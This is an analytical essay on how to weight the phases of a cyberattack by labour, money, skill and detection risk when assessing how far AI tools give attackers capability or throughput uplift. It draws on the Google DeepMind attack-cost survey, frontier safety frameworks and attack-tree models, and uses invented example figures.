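A tool that lets a novice do an expert's task also saves the expert time, so it gives the novice capability uplift and the expert throughput uplift. An assessor who tests only experts will therefore find only throughput uplift. The assessor can detect capability uplift by having people below the skill threshold try the phase with and without the tool.

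Capability uplift includes more than new attackers. Murray and colleagues also model "target uplift", where attackers can take on bigger and better-defended victims. They pair two scenarios with the same level of criminal and the same kind of extortion, one against small businesses and one against large ones, to see whether AI lowers the barrier to moving from one to the other. A group that makes this move has gained capability, even though the number of attackers is unchanged.

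The two kinds of uplift can have the same effect on the total number of attacks. If $A$ is the number of attackers, $m$ the attempts each makes in a year and $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks is

$$A \times m \times p$$

In an example with invented figures, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year and succeed 20% of the time, which gives 200 successful attacks. A tool that doubles their attempts adds another 200. A tool that brings in 100 new groups, which also make 10 attempts each but succeed only 5% of the time, adds 50. It would need to bring in 400 such groups to match the first tool. Throughput uplift can therefore matter more than capability uplift even when the skill threshold has fallen a long way, as long as the newcomers are few or rarely succeed.

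*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies a single volume of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, so its formula doesn't show whether extra attacks come from new attackers or from more attempts by existing ones. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker separately. In their models, AI increases both, along with the chance of success and the damage, and no single factor dominates across the nine scenarios. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

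Splitting the volume is also difficult. Nine security experts estimated the factors for one of the nine scenarios, and they disagreed far more about numbers of attackers and attempts than about chances of success, partly because a probability can't go above one, while a guess about how many people would take up hacking if it were easier has no such limit.

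## Money: cash outlay and the pricing of labour

The invented intrusion takes 100 days of work and $40,000 in cash. To add the two, an assessor has to price a day of work. At $1,000 a day, the intrusion costs $140,000, of which $40,000 is cash outlay and $100,000 is priced labour, an estimate of what the attacker's days are worth.

A skilled attacker with $50,000 can afford this intrusion, even though its estimated cost is $140,000, because the estimate includes labour the attacker can do personally. An attacker with no skills has to hire people for all the work and pay the full $140,000 in cash. The cost estimates in O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract on attack trees from a book about securing servers, assume an attacker who hires others for every task. *An Alternative* suggests that time estimates might be more useful if the attacker is a skilled hacker.

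Government hackers receive a salary whether or not they attack anyone, so one more intrusion adds nothing to the payroll. But the government gives up the other work they would have done in that time, which economists call the opportunity cost.

### The price of a day

Researchers price labour very differently. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) values an attacker's time at $100 an hour. Murray and colleagues assume that a Russian cybersecurity professional earns $30,000 a year, while Rodriguez and colleagues price their experts at $500,000 a year. At 2,000 working hours a year, these salaries come to $15 and $250 an hour, a difference of about seventeen times.

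Even one person's time can have two reasonable prices. Murray and colleagues use the $30,000 salary to check whether one of their extortion scenarios is plausible. In it, a group of ten people makes 200 attempts a year, succeeds in 6.4% of them and collects $165,000 each time, or about $2.1 million. That is $210,000 a person, and perhaps $150,000 after costs. A Russian member of the group could expect $30,000 from a legal employer, but would give up $150,000 by spending the year on another attack. The right price depends on whether the assessor wants to explain the choice of crime over legal work or the choice of one attack over another.

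Some costs don't need a price for labour but are hard to assign to a phase. The criminals in this scenario rent their malicious software from an operator who takes about 20% of each ransom. They owe the operator $33,000 after a success and nothing after a failure, or about $2,100 per attempt on average. A group with no savings can use expensive software on these terms, so an assessor who recorded the $33,000 as cash needed in advance would overstate how hard the attack is to afford.

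### Why assessors convert costs to money

Money is the most popular common unit, partly because it is easy to add up. Hardware already has a price, and labour can be priced by choosing a salary. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* starts from the hypothesis that an attacker's resources reduce to money plus a few personal characteristics.

Assessors can also compare a cost in money with what the attack earns, which they cannot do with hours alone. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* calculates the opportunity cost of several ways to send deceptive emails to 112 people, and how much each success has to bring in to cover it. If the work took seven hours, for example, it would cost $700, and if seven people fell for the email, each would have to be worth at least $100 to the attacker.

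Costs in money also suit attack trees. Schneier on Security's *Attack Trees* adds up the costs of steps the attacker must complete together and, where the attacker can choose between steps, counts only the cheapest. The cost of a phase is therefore that of the cheapest way through it, which can change when somebody starts selling a substitute.

Suppose the attacker in the invented intrusion could buy all of weaponization for $50,000. Doing it themselves takes $30,000 in cash and 40 days, which comes to $70,000 if a day is worth $1,000. Buying is then cheaper, and the phase falls from 50% of the total cost to 42%. But an attacker who values a day at less than $500 would do the work themselves. The price of labour can therefore change whether the attacker buys or builds, as well as the weight of each phase.

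Company policy gave assessors another reason to want a single total. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) lists the capability levels at which the company thinks its models could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One of the levels for cyberattacks was a model that could significantly assist high-impact attacks, "resulting in overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more". To tell whether an overall cost has fallen tenfold, assessors must first add up its parts.

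Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has since changed the wording, and the level is now enough uplift with high-impact attacks to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on the number of attacks, their success rate and the damage they do, so a fall in cost is now only part of the evidence. The older wording was in force when Rodriguez and colleagues published their survey of attack costs.

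### The Google DeepMind survey

Rodriguez and colleagues used the survey to have experts validate a list of likely bottlenecks, which they had drawn up using threat intelligence from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) describes bottlenecks as the stages where AI could significantly disrupt the traditional costs of an attack.

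They picked thirteen attacks that had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, significant economic damage or state-level espionage. They left out anything before 2010, because defences have changed since then. The attacks were:

- Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which hit critical infrastructure.
- WannaCry, NotPetya and the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, which destroyed data or held it to ransom.
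- SolarWinds, Duqu 2.0, the 2023 Storm-0558 intrusion at Microsoft and the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which were state espionage.
- The breaches at Target, Anthem, Equifax and Marriott, which exposed large amounts of data.

Ten offensive security experts at Google each assessed two of the attacks. For every phase, they read a detailed description of what the attacker did and achieved, then estimated what it would take a Google cyber expert of median skill to replicate the phase without AI tools.

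Each estimate had two parts, days of human effort and direct expenses such as hardware and infrastructure. As in *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*, the estimators gave ranges and rated their confidence in them. They estimated the minimum for a sophisticated attacker so that the original attackers' mistakes would not inflate the cost.

Seven attacks had two reviewers, who read each other's estimates and reasoning and could revise their own. Six had one reviewer, and a second expert commented anonymously.

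Rodriguez and colleagues then priced the days at the $500,000 salary, added the direct expenses and calculated each phase's percentage of the total. They called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total. This threshold is low, because if seven phases cost the same, each would make up 14% and count as a bottleneck.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost where it was a bottleneck |
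|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

Without SolarWinds, actions on objectives fall to 11.00% and $16,500. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that bottlenecks were spread more evenly across phases in the major data breaches than in the other attacks.

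### Shares and dollars

The two averages cover different sets of attacks. The dollar figures include only the attacks in which the phase was a bottleneck, so the set differs from row to row and the column doesn't add up to the cost of any attack. The shares appear to be averages over all thirteen attacks, because they add up to about 100%. They can't cover only the bottleneck cases, because four of them are below the 10% that makes a phase a bottleneck.

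An assessor who wants weights should therefore use the shares, but these can also mislead. Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine attacks and took less than 10% of the cost in the other four. It must have taken about half of the cost in the nine, since the average over all thirteen is 35.94%. A weight of 36% is too low for most of the attacks and much too high for the rest.

Reconnaissance has a larger share than actions on objectives (19.20% against 17.60%), but actions on objectives cost nearly twelve times as much in dollars. Most of the difference comes from a single attack, SolarWinds, in which attackers hid malicious code in a software company's updates and used it to spy on some of the company's customers, including American government agencies.

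The five attacks average $525,000, or $2,625,000 in total, and the four other than SolarWinds total only $66,000. SolarWinds therefore accounts for about $2.56 million, which would pay for five years of one expert's work. Removing it from the set of thirteen attacks cuts the average share of cost spent on actions on objectives from 17.60% to 11.00%, which implies that this phase took about 97% of the cost of SolarWinds.

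This is probably because the phase included all the spying that followed the first break-in, across many organisations. An assessor who counted each victim as a separate intrusion would get a much smaller figure. The larger figure also rests on the judgment of one or two experts, with comments from a colleague if there was only one.

Actions on objectives rank first in dollars when SolarWinds is included and fifth when it is excluded. By share they rank third either way, since no single attack can move an average share over thirteen attacks by more than a thirteenth. An average of dollars has no such limit, so one very expensive attack can determine the ranking. Shares are a better guide to a typical attack. But if most of the harm comes from a few very expensive operations, averaging shares may give them too little weight, because it counts SolarWinds as just one case among thirteen. It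 might be best to report typical attacks and very expensive ones separately.

The order-of-magnitude threshold was demanding, given these shares, because a tenfold reduction means removing 90% of the cost. In an attack with the average shares, a free tool that did all of the weaponization would remove only 36%. To reach 90%, the tool would have to do the five most expensive phases in full. In SolarWinds, doing the actions on objectives alone would have been enough.

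The estimates cover only the cost of copying attacks that worked. They leave out what the attackers spent on failed attempts, so a phase that usually takes three tries may appear to cost a third of what it does. The experts also replicated each attack as it happened, whereas an attack tree is used to find the cheapest route to the same result. For Stuxnet the two costs are probably close, because the system it attacked was so unusual, but a criminal today might find a cheaper way into a company like Target.

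### A single salary

Rodriguez and colleagues gave every expert the same imaginary attacker, which made their estimates comparable. Otherwise, some experts would have pictured a criminal and others a spy. But when every day of the attacker's work has the same price, the salary adds very little information about the phases.

Let $k_i$ be the cash outlay for phase $i$ and $L_i$ its labour in days, with totals $K$ and $L$, and let $p$ be the price of a day. The weight in money is

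$$w_i = \frac{k_i + pL_i}{K + pL}$$

With no cash outlay, $p$ cancels and the weights are the same as those for labour time. Otherwise, each weight falls between the phase's share of the cash and its share of the labour, and a higher salary moves it closer to the labour share. The dollar figures in a survey with a large salary and small expenses therefore mostly reflect working days.

The table below prices the invented intrusion in four ways. At 250 working days a year, salaries of $30,000 and $500,000 come to $120 and $2,000 a day. In the last column, the weaponization expert earns $3,000 a day and proficient people earn $1,000.

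| Phase (invented figures) | All days at $120 | All days at $1,000 | All days at $2,000 | Expert days at $3,000, others at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 6.5% | 15% | 17% | 9.5% |
| Weaponization | 67% | 50% | 46% | 68% |
| Delivery and exploitation | 9% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Actions inside the network | 18% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Total cost | $52,000 | $140,000 | $240,000 | $220,000 |

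Tripling the price of the expert raises the weight of weaponization from 50% to 68%. It also pushes reconnaissance below 10%, so by the survey's definition reconnaissance is no longer a bottleneck, although it still takes 20 days and $1,000. Reconnaissance also falls below 10% when everybody earns the Russian salary, because labour is then so cheap that the weights depend mostly on cash, and reconnaissance uses little cash.

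The survey prices labour at a single salary, which probably understates the cost of weaponization because the work needs scarce skills. In an attack with the average shares, if weaponization were all labour and each day of it were priced at three times that salary, its share would rise from 36% to about 63%. That is close to an upper limit, because some of the cost is presumably cash, and the market price of a tool already reflects how few people can make it. The same expert work can therefore count for more when the attacker buys it than when a team member does it at the standard salary.

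Nobody knows how much to raise the price of expert days. The factor of three is invented. A real factor would have to come from wages or training costs, and both are poor guides to what criminals pay. Rodriguez and colleagues call their $500,000 a variable, so others could try different values, but anyone doing so would need the days and expenses for each phase, not just the combined averages.

Pricing skill separately also makes capability uplift visible. Suppose a free AI tool lets a proficient person do the weaponization instead of an expert, but the work still takes 40 days. If everyone is priced at the same day rate, the intrusion costs $140,000 both before and after, so the tool appears to save nothing. If experts are priced at $3,000 a day, the cost falls from $220,000 to $140,000, a saving of 36%. This understates the change for a group that couldn't find an expert at any price.

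### What the experts did not estimate

Rodriguez and colleagues define cost in terms of time, effort, knowledge and scalability. The survey measures time and effort in days of work, so it reflects knowledge only where harder work takes more days.

The survey leaves out scalability because it prices each attack only once. Suppose the attacker in the invented intrusion reuses the weaponization against ten targets but repeats the other phases for each one. At $1,000 a day, weaponization then costs $7,000 per target, while the other phases still cost $70,000. Weaponization's share of the cost falls from 50% to 9%, and it too stops being a bottleneck. Attackers who reuse their tools like this, as many criminals do, probably spend most of their money on the phases they have to repeat for every victim.

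The seven phases also leave out some of the work. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, which forecasts how AI will affect the number of cyberattacks, describes the Google DeepMind analysis as far more comprehensive than its own but criticises it for omitting "softer" skills such as money laundering. The institute's own list of steps ends with turning the attack into money. That step can be a real expense for a criminal group, and including it would lower the percentages for all the other phases.

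*Attack Chain Analyses* also avoids cost shares. It looks for rate-limiting steps, which get much harder as the number of attacks grows. For example, an attacker might run out of suitable victims even if finding them accounts for a tiny share of the cost.

The survey did not ask about the chance or consequences of discovery. An expert who imagined the attacker working slowly and carefully could have added days to an estimate, but the survey had no way to record them separately. The list of likely bottlenecks that the survey was meant to validate includes evading detection, hiding where an attack came from and keeping an unknown flaw secret, none of which is naturally measured in days or dollars.

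The omission probably affects some phases more than others. Flynn and colleagues report that existing AI evaluations often overlook evasion and persistence (how attackers hide and keep their access), where AI could be particularly effective. Rodriguez and colleagues place these skills mainly in the later phases, such as installation and command and control. Those two phases have the lowest shares in the survey, less than 10% combined, so an assessor who divided forty test runs according to the survey would give them about four.

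## Detection risk: the chance and the price of being discovered

An attacker may have enough time, skill and money for an intrusion and still decide against it because the defender might notice. Detection risk has two parts, a chance and a loss. If $p_i$ is the chance of discovery in phase $i$ and $\ell_i$ is what discovery would then cost the attacker, the expected loss is

$$R_i = p_i \times \ell_i$$

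A 30% chance of losing 10 working days gives an expected loss of three days, and so does a 1% chance of losing 300. A cautious attacker may still find the 1% chance worse, because losing 300 days could end the project. An assessor should therefore report the chance of detection and the size of the loss as well as the expected loss.

### What the attacker loses

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, compares hacking with older forms of subversion, such as placing a spy inside an institution. A secret war can continue after its cover is blown, but a subversive operation usually fails once the victim discovers it. The losses can include:

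- Access. The defender can cancel stolen passwords and remove the attacker's software, as Maschmeyer explains in an article for the website Lawfare.
- Tools. Once the flaw behind an exploit becomes known, the software's maker can fix it, and the exploit stops working on every machine that gets the fix. This can take a while. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, cite a study in which about 30% of published flaws remained unpatched after a month.
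- Anonymity. Investigators may work out who was responsible, which is called attribution.
- Freedom. The police may arrest the people involved, if they can reach them.
- Political standing. Another state may retaliate or become more hostile, and other possible victims may improve their defences.

Not every discovery causes all of these losses, or even ends the campaign. Axelrod and Iliev describe Chinese espionage against American companies as frequently discovered. It damaged relations between the two governments, but it continued because many targets had weak defences.

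Sometimes the attacker wants the victim to know about the attack. A criminal who locks a company's files has to announce it to collect a ransom, so discovery matters to that attacker only before the files are locked. An assessor has to decide when discovery stops being a loss.

### How it differs from the other costs

Attackers spend time and money whether or not the attack works, but they face the consequences of discovery only if they are caught. They don't need to save up before taking that risk, as they would to buy a $30,000 tool.

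Detection risk also depends on the defender. Axelrod and Iliev note that an attacker's tool is less likely to survive use against a well-protected target than against a careless one. The invented intrusion's 30% chance of discovery inside the network therefore applies to a particular attacker facing a particular defender. An estimate of detection risk needs to state the level of defence it assumes, as an estimate of labour needs to state the level of skill.

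The loss from being caught also grows during the intrusion, from a day's work on the first day to possibly everything on the last.

### Combining the chances

In the invented intrusion, the chances of discovery in each phase are 1%, 0%, 10% and 30%, which add up to 41%. The chance of discovery over the whole intrusion is a little lower, because an attacker caught during delivery never reaches the phases inside the network.

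Let $p_i$ be the chance that the defender discovers the intrusion during phase $i$, given that they haven't discovered it earlier. The chance of staying undiscovered throughout is the product of the chances of getting through each phase, and the chance of discovery is what remains:

$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

This gives 1 − 0.99 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 38%, which is close to the 41% found by adding the chances. For four phases with a 30% chance each, however, adding would give an impossible 120%, when the true figure is 76%.

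Experts who estimate each phase separately may overlook the condition in this definition. A defender who sees a suspicious email may not discover the intrusion, but may watch the network more closely afterwards. The chance of discovery inside the network is then higher than if the email had gone unnoticed.

Weights need a quantity that adds up, and logarithms turn a product into a sum. Define the exposure of a phase as

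$$e_i = -\ln(1-p_i)$$

The exposures of the phases add up to the exposure of the whole intrusion, so each phase's share is its exposure divided by the total.

| Phase (invented figures) | Chance of discovery | Exposure | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1% | 0.010 | 2% |
| Weaponization | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Delivery and exploitation | 10% | 0.105 | 22% |
| Actions inside the network | 30% | 0.357 | 76% |
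| Whole intrusion | 38% | 0.472 | 100% |

An assessor who weights the phases by detection risk would give 30 of 40 test runs to actions inside the network, 9 to delivery and exploitation, 1 to reconnaissance and none to weaponization. Weights based on cash gave weaponization 30 runs.

Weighting by exposure is also robust to how an assessor divides the phases. Splitting the row for actions inside the network into three rows with equal exposure would leave each with about 25% of the total, still slightly more than delivery and exploitation. When the phases were weighted by elapsed time, that row lost its lead after the same split.

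### Late discovery

The shares of exposure treat every discovery as equally bad. To account for the work that discovery wastes, an assessor can multiply the chance that discovery comes in a phase by the labour spent up to that point.

There is a 1% chance that the defender discovers the invented intrusion during reconnaissance, a 9.9% chance during delivery and exploitation (0.99 × 0.1) and a 26.7% chance inside the network (0.99 × 0.9 × 0.3). If discovery always comes at the end of a phase, the attacker has by then spent 20, 65 or 100 days of labour. The expected waste is

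$$0.01 \times 20 + 0.099 \times 65 + 0.267 \times 100 \approx 33 \text{ days}$$

Discovery inside the network accounts for 80% of that, compared with 76% of the exposure.

Weaponization still matters in this calculation, although it has no chance of being discovered, because the attacker spent 40 of the days at stake in the later phases on it. The expected waste depends on how much the defender learns as well as on whether they notice anything. If the defender removes the attacker but never learns how the exploit works, the attacker can use it again, and the expected waste falls to about 19 days.

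### Speed and exposure

Working slowly gives the defender more days in which to notice. If the chance of discovery on any one day is $h$, the chance over $d$ days is

$$1-(1-h)^d$$

The 30% chance of detection inside the network is about 0.6% a day over the phase's 60 days. If the attacker finished in 30 days with the same daily chance, the total would fall to 16%.

But faster work may be easier to detect, because there is more activity each day and the attacker has less time to learn how the target works. If halving the time doubled the daily chance of detection, the total would stay at about 30%, and if it tripled the daily chance, the total would rise to about 42%. Halving the time therefore reduces the risk only if the daily chance less than doubles. Nobody has published a general figure for how quickly the daily chance rises with speed, and it probably differs a lot between networks.

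Maschmeyer describes a wider version of this trade-off, which he calls the subversive trilemma. Attackers want speed, intense effects and control, but improving one tends to worsen the others. Speed is the time from the start of the operation to its effects. Intensity is how severe the effects are and how many targets they reach. Control covers both the target system and the effects produced through it, and an attacker who is discovered loses it.

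An attacker who moves faster has less time for reconnaissance, which makes mistakes and discovery more likely. Attacking more targets also creates more victims who might notice. Stuxnet, for example, spread far beyond the Iranian plant it was meant for, apparently by accident, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it.

Axelrod and Iliev compare Stuxnet, which avoided detection for 17 months, with an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco that they attribute to Iran. The Aramco attack reached 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the program suggested that its makers had hurried.

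This fits the idea that haste leads to discovery but is weak evidence for it. The Aramco attack destroyed data, which a victim would notice however carefully the attacker had prepared. Axelrod and Iliev also think that Iran wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it wasn't passive, and a secret attack could not have done that.

Some operations are slow for reasons other than secrecy. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could help within hours. It attributes the delay to the patient style of organisation that Cyber Command inherited from the National Security Agency, rather than to the technology. An assessor therefore can't assume that an attacker needed all of a long phase to stay hidden.

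Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer ignores several key factors when he concludes from the trilemma that cyber operations have limited strategic use. Maschmeyer (2022) replies that the operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. Weighting the phases requires only the narrower claim that attackers often have to accept a higher risk of discovery to move faster, which seems plausible even if Healey is right about strategy.

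Staying hidden takes extra time, skill and money, and an estimate of labour for a careful attacker already includes some of that. An assessor can easily count the same risk twice by then adding the detection risk of a careless attacker. The estimates of labour and detection risk need to describe the same attacker, working at the same pace.

An assessor who calculates the cheapest route can make the opposite mistake. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* notes that a cheaper set of resources may make an attack less stealthy. The cheapest way through a phase may therefore be a noisy one that a cautious attacker would never use.

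### When to use a tool that might be lost

Axelrod and Iliev built a model of when an attacker should use a tool that works against a particular target. Using it may reveal it, but an attacker who waits may find that somebody has fixed the flaw in the meantime. The model has two main quantities:

- Stealth, $S$, is the chance that the tool will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, $P$, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it.

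The attacker knows what is at stake this year but not what will be at stake later. Let $V$ be the long-term value of having the tool and $w$ the discount for having to wait a year. Using the tool now gives the current stakes $s$ plus $wSV$, and keeping it gives $wPV$. The attacker should therefore use it when

$$s \geq w(P-S)V$$

The right-hand side has the same form as detection risk. $P-S$ is the extra chance of losing the tool by using it, and $wV$ is what the attacker would lose.

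In one of their examples, each year's stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, the discount is 0.9 and persistence is 0.8. With a stealth of 0.1, the tool is worth 4.29, and using it lowers its expected future value by 0.9 × 0.7 × 4.29, or about 2.7. The attacker should therefore wait for stakes of at least 3. With a stealth of 0.8, using the tool adds no risk, so the attacker should use it every year, and its value rises to 12.5.

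Lower detection risk therefore makes existing attacks safer for the attacker and makes others worthwhile that previously didn't justify the risk of losing the tool. An assessor who counted only the reduced risk in attacks that already happen would miss the additional ones.

Stealth in this model covers only the tool's survival. Axelrod and Iliev say that the gains and losses from using the tool should also include political effects and greater vigilance among defenders. They suggest that Stuxnet's makers may not have given these enough weight, because they probably didn't expect the code to escape.

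### Two attackers

Suppose a criminal group and a state espionage unit could both carry out the invented intrusion, with the same 38% chance of discovery. The criminals have many other possible victims and can reuse most of their work, so they would lose 10 working days if discovered. The espionage unit would need 2,000 working days to replace the access and tools that support its campaign of several years. For simplicity, each group's loss is the same in every phase.

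| Working days (invented figures) | Criminal group | Espionage unit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if discovered | 10 | 2,000 |
| Expected loss | 4 | 750 |
| Saving from a tool that does all the weaponization | 40 | 40 |
| Saving from a tool that halves the chance of discovery inside the network | 1 | 270 |

The criminals would much prefer the weaponization tool, and the espionage unit would much prefer the one that reduces discovery. But the shares of exposure are the same for both attackers. They show the phases where discovery is most likely, but not whether the attacker cares much about it.

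Axelrod and Iliev's model gives a similar contrast. Criminals who sell stolen card details face roughly the same stakes every year, so they gain nothing by waiting and should use a tool as soon and for as long as they can. States face enormous stakes on rare occasions, which makes it worth protecting a tool until one arises.

Criminals can face serious risk even if they lose little each time they are discovered. The extortion group that Murray and colleagues model makes 200 attempts a year. If each attempt carried an independent 0.1% chance of arrest, the chance of arrest within a year would be 18%, a risk that would look negligible in an assessment of a single intrusion.

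Red teams, who attack systems with permission to test them, have tried to imitate attackers who fear discovery. *Modeling Behavior of the Cyber Terrorist* (2010), a blog post, summarises an article by Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood on one such attempt. The red team followed assumptions from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, and imagined an opponent who could raise hundreds of thousands to a few million dollars, but who was very averse to risk and would regard early detection as a serious setback.

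The team's attacks counted as successful only if they met their objective and stayed undetected. The team spent most of its time gathering intelligence on the target and gave up on attacks whose risk exceeded its threshold. Its fear of discovery therefore added to the time spent on reconnaissance and reduced the number of attacks it carried out. An assessor who measured only the labour in completed attacks would count the reconnaissance but miss the abandoned attempts. The experiment provides little evidence of how common such cautious attackers are, because the team was told from the start to avoid risk.

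Sandia's *Red Team Metrics v1.0* (2008), a set of slides from an American national laboratory, separates an attacker's tolerance for being discovered from their willingness to risk punishment. Its examples of commitment include finding detection unacceptable, being willing to risk prison, and working slowly or fast. A spy working from their own country might fear exposure even with little fear of prison, while a criminal who is afraid of prison might not mind if the victim notices.

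### Why assessments leave it out

Detection risk is hard to estimate from past attacks. Companies rarely publish the attempts they stop early and can't publish the ones they never notice, so the public record contains mostly attacks that got a long way before somebody found them. To estimate the chance of discovery, an assessor would need to know the total number of attacks, including the unnoticed ones. The Google DeepMind survey can't supply that number, because it covers only attacks that succeeded.

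Experiments have a different problem. Test environments seldom contain a defender who is trying to find the attacker, and the attacker usually loses nothing if discovered. The students in the Chalmers pilot and the red team both had permission to break in, and the red team had to be told to act as if discovery mattered.

Most hacking challenges also reward only success. Rodriguez and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the hidden text appeared within 30 interactions, so in a challenge with no detection system, a noisy solution scored the same as a quiet one. Their challenges on staying hidden do test whether a model can avoid detection. But the researchers suggest measuring cost reduction by completion time, success rate, the expertise required and how easily the model can repeat the task on many targets, none of which measures how much a model reduces the expected loss from discovery.

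Putting a defender in the test would help, but the result would apply only to defences like the ones tested. An assessor would need to test several levels of defence to find out how far the weights depend on them, with enough attempts at each level to estimate the probability of discovery. If that probability were 1%, for instance, a hundred attempts would produce one discovery on average.

The other costs are also easier to quantify. Sandia quotes the security writer Jaquith, who says that a good metric should be cheap to gather, consistent, and expressed as a number with a unit such as hours or dollars. The probability of discovery is a number, but estimates of it are rarely cheap or consistent, and the losses from discovery range from a cancelled password to a prison sentence.

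Some models leave out discovery by design. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* rules out unlikely attackers by their money, time, skill, access and willingness to break the law. It doesn't rule out an attacker who has all of these but can't risk being noticed. Discovery can be modelled, since the same paper cites earlier work on attack trees by Buldas and colleagues that includes penalties and their probabilities. Marks, in *Towards a Measurement Technique for Risk Management*, likewise treats the effort an attack takes and the chance that an intrusion detection system detects it as separate quantities to measure.

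## Exchange rates between costs, and the cost that limits an attacker

An assessor who has estimated the time, skill, money and detection risk of every phase has several rankings and has to choose one or combine them. Combining them takes exchange rates. An exchange rate is how much of one cost an attacker would give up to save one unit of another, and a salary of $1,000 a day is one example, between labour and cash. The argument for a single weight needs three premises:

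1. Every cost has a price in a common unit, which in practice means money.
2. Once priced, the costs add.
3. The price is the same for all phases and all attackers.

If all three assumptions were true, each phase would have one total cost and there would be one correct set of weights. None is entirely true, and the assumption of a uniform price causes the most trouble.

### The price of discovery

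In the invented intrusion, a single exchange rate decides which phase ranks first. Let labour cost $1,000 a day, and let $D$ be what discovery costs the attacker on top of the work already done. If $k_i$ is the cash for phase $i$, $L_i$ its days of labour and $r_i$ the chance that discovery comes in that phase, the phase costs

$$c_i = k_i + 1000L_i + r_iD$$

| Phase (invented figures) | Chance that discovery comes here | Cost if discovery costs nothing | Cost if it costs $100,000 | Cost if it costs $1 million |
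|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1% | $21,000 | $22,000 | $31,000 |
| Weaponization | 0% | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Delivery and exploitation | 9.9% | $9,000 | $18,900 | $108,000 |
| Actions inside the network | 26.7% | $40,000 | $66,700 | $307,300 |
| Total | 37.6% | $140,000 | $177,600 | $516,300 |

Weaponization is the most expensive phase if discovery costs $100,000, but ranks third if discovery costs $1 million. Actions inside the network overtake it at about $112,000, where 26.7% of the discovery cost $D$ equals the $30,000 difference between the two phases. Delivery and exploitation overtakes it at about $616,000. Above $4.9 million, reconnaissance also costs more, and weaponization ranks last.

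Real attackers probably fall on both sides of these thresholds. If discovered, the criminal group in the last section would lose 10 working days, worth $10,000 at this price, and the espionage unit would lose 2,000 days, worth $2 million. Weaponization ranks first for the criminal group and third for the espionage unit, although both carry out the same intrusion.

The table assigns the loss to the phase where discovery happens. An assessor could assign some of it to weaponization instead, because discovery may ruin the tool the attacker made in that phase. Weaponization would then keep its lead for longer.

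### Whether every cost has a price

Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, put a price on everything, including the penalties for getting caught. They assume that attackers want profit, attack only when they expect one, and choose the most profitable way. With costs $C$, gains $G$ and a chance of success $p$, the expected outcome for the attacker is

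$$-C + p\,(G - qF) - (1-p)\,q'F'$$

Here $q$ is the chance of being caught after a success and $F$ the penalty, while $q'$ and $F'$ are the same quantities after a failure. In one of their examples, an attack costs $14,000 and has a 10% chance of bringing in $150,000. A successful attacker has a 1% chance of a $200,000 penalty, and an unsuccessful one a 10% chance of a $10,000 penalty. The expected outcome is a loss of $100, so a rational attacker would not attack.

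The prices also have to be precise. In the example, if the penalty after a failure were $8,000 instead of $10,000, the attacker would expect to gain $80 and would attack. Few people could say whether avoiding a month in prison is worth $8,000 or $10,000 to a stranger.

Buldas and colleagues defend their prices by arguing that money already motivates most rational attackers, and that attacks are increasingly for sale, so each will eventually have "its true price". This is partly right, since a hired hacker's fee presumably includes some payment for the risk of arrest, which gives that risk a rough market price. But the diplomatic trouble a government risks has no market price. Buldas and colleagues accept that terrorism fits their model badly, and cite a 2004 report that linked only 1% of threats to terrorist motives. State espionage seems a bigger exception. The most expensive phase in the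 Google DeepMind survey was the spying in the SolarWinds attack, and the spies weren't trying to make a profit.

Skill is hard to convert into money because it is often available only as a ranking, and a rank can't be multiplied by a price. Fila and Wideł (2019), in *Efficient attack–defense tree analysis using Pareto attribute domains*, call translating every attribute into money "cumbersome" for this reason.

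### No common unit, but still a comparison

Chang (2013), a philosopher, recommends in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* calling two values incommensurable when no cardinal scale can measure both. A cardinal scale has units, so it can measure one thing as 20 units more than another or, if it has a true zero, as three times as much. Without a common unit, the two values have no general exchange rate.

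Chang points out that the two values may still be comparable. People can rank things by importance without saying how far apart they are, or compare them imprecisely, with a rough range instead of an exact number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" in a stronger sense, to mean that neither thing is better and they aren't equally good either.

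Comparisons also need what Chang calls a covering consideration, the respect in which one thing is better than another. Two paintings may be impossible to compare for beauty but easy to compare for market price. "Which phase costs the most?" lacks a covering consideration. "Which phase keeps out the most criminal groups?" is a better question because it supplies one, and it might have an answer even if nobody can add a day of work to a chance of arrest.

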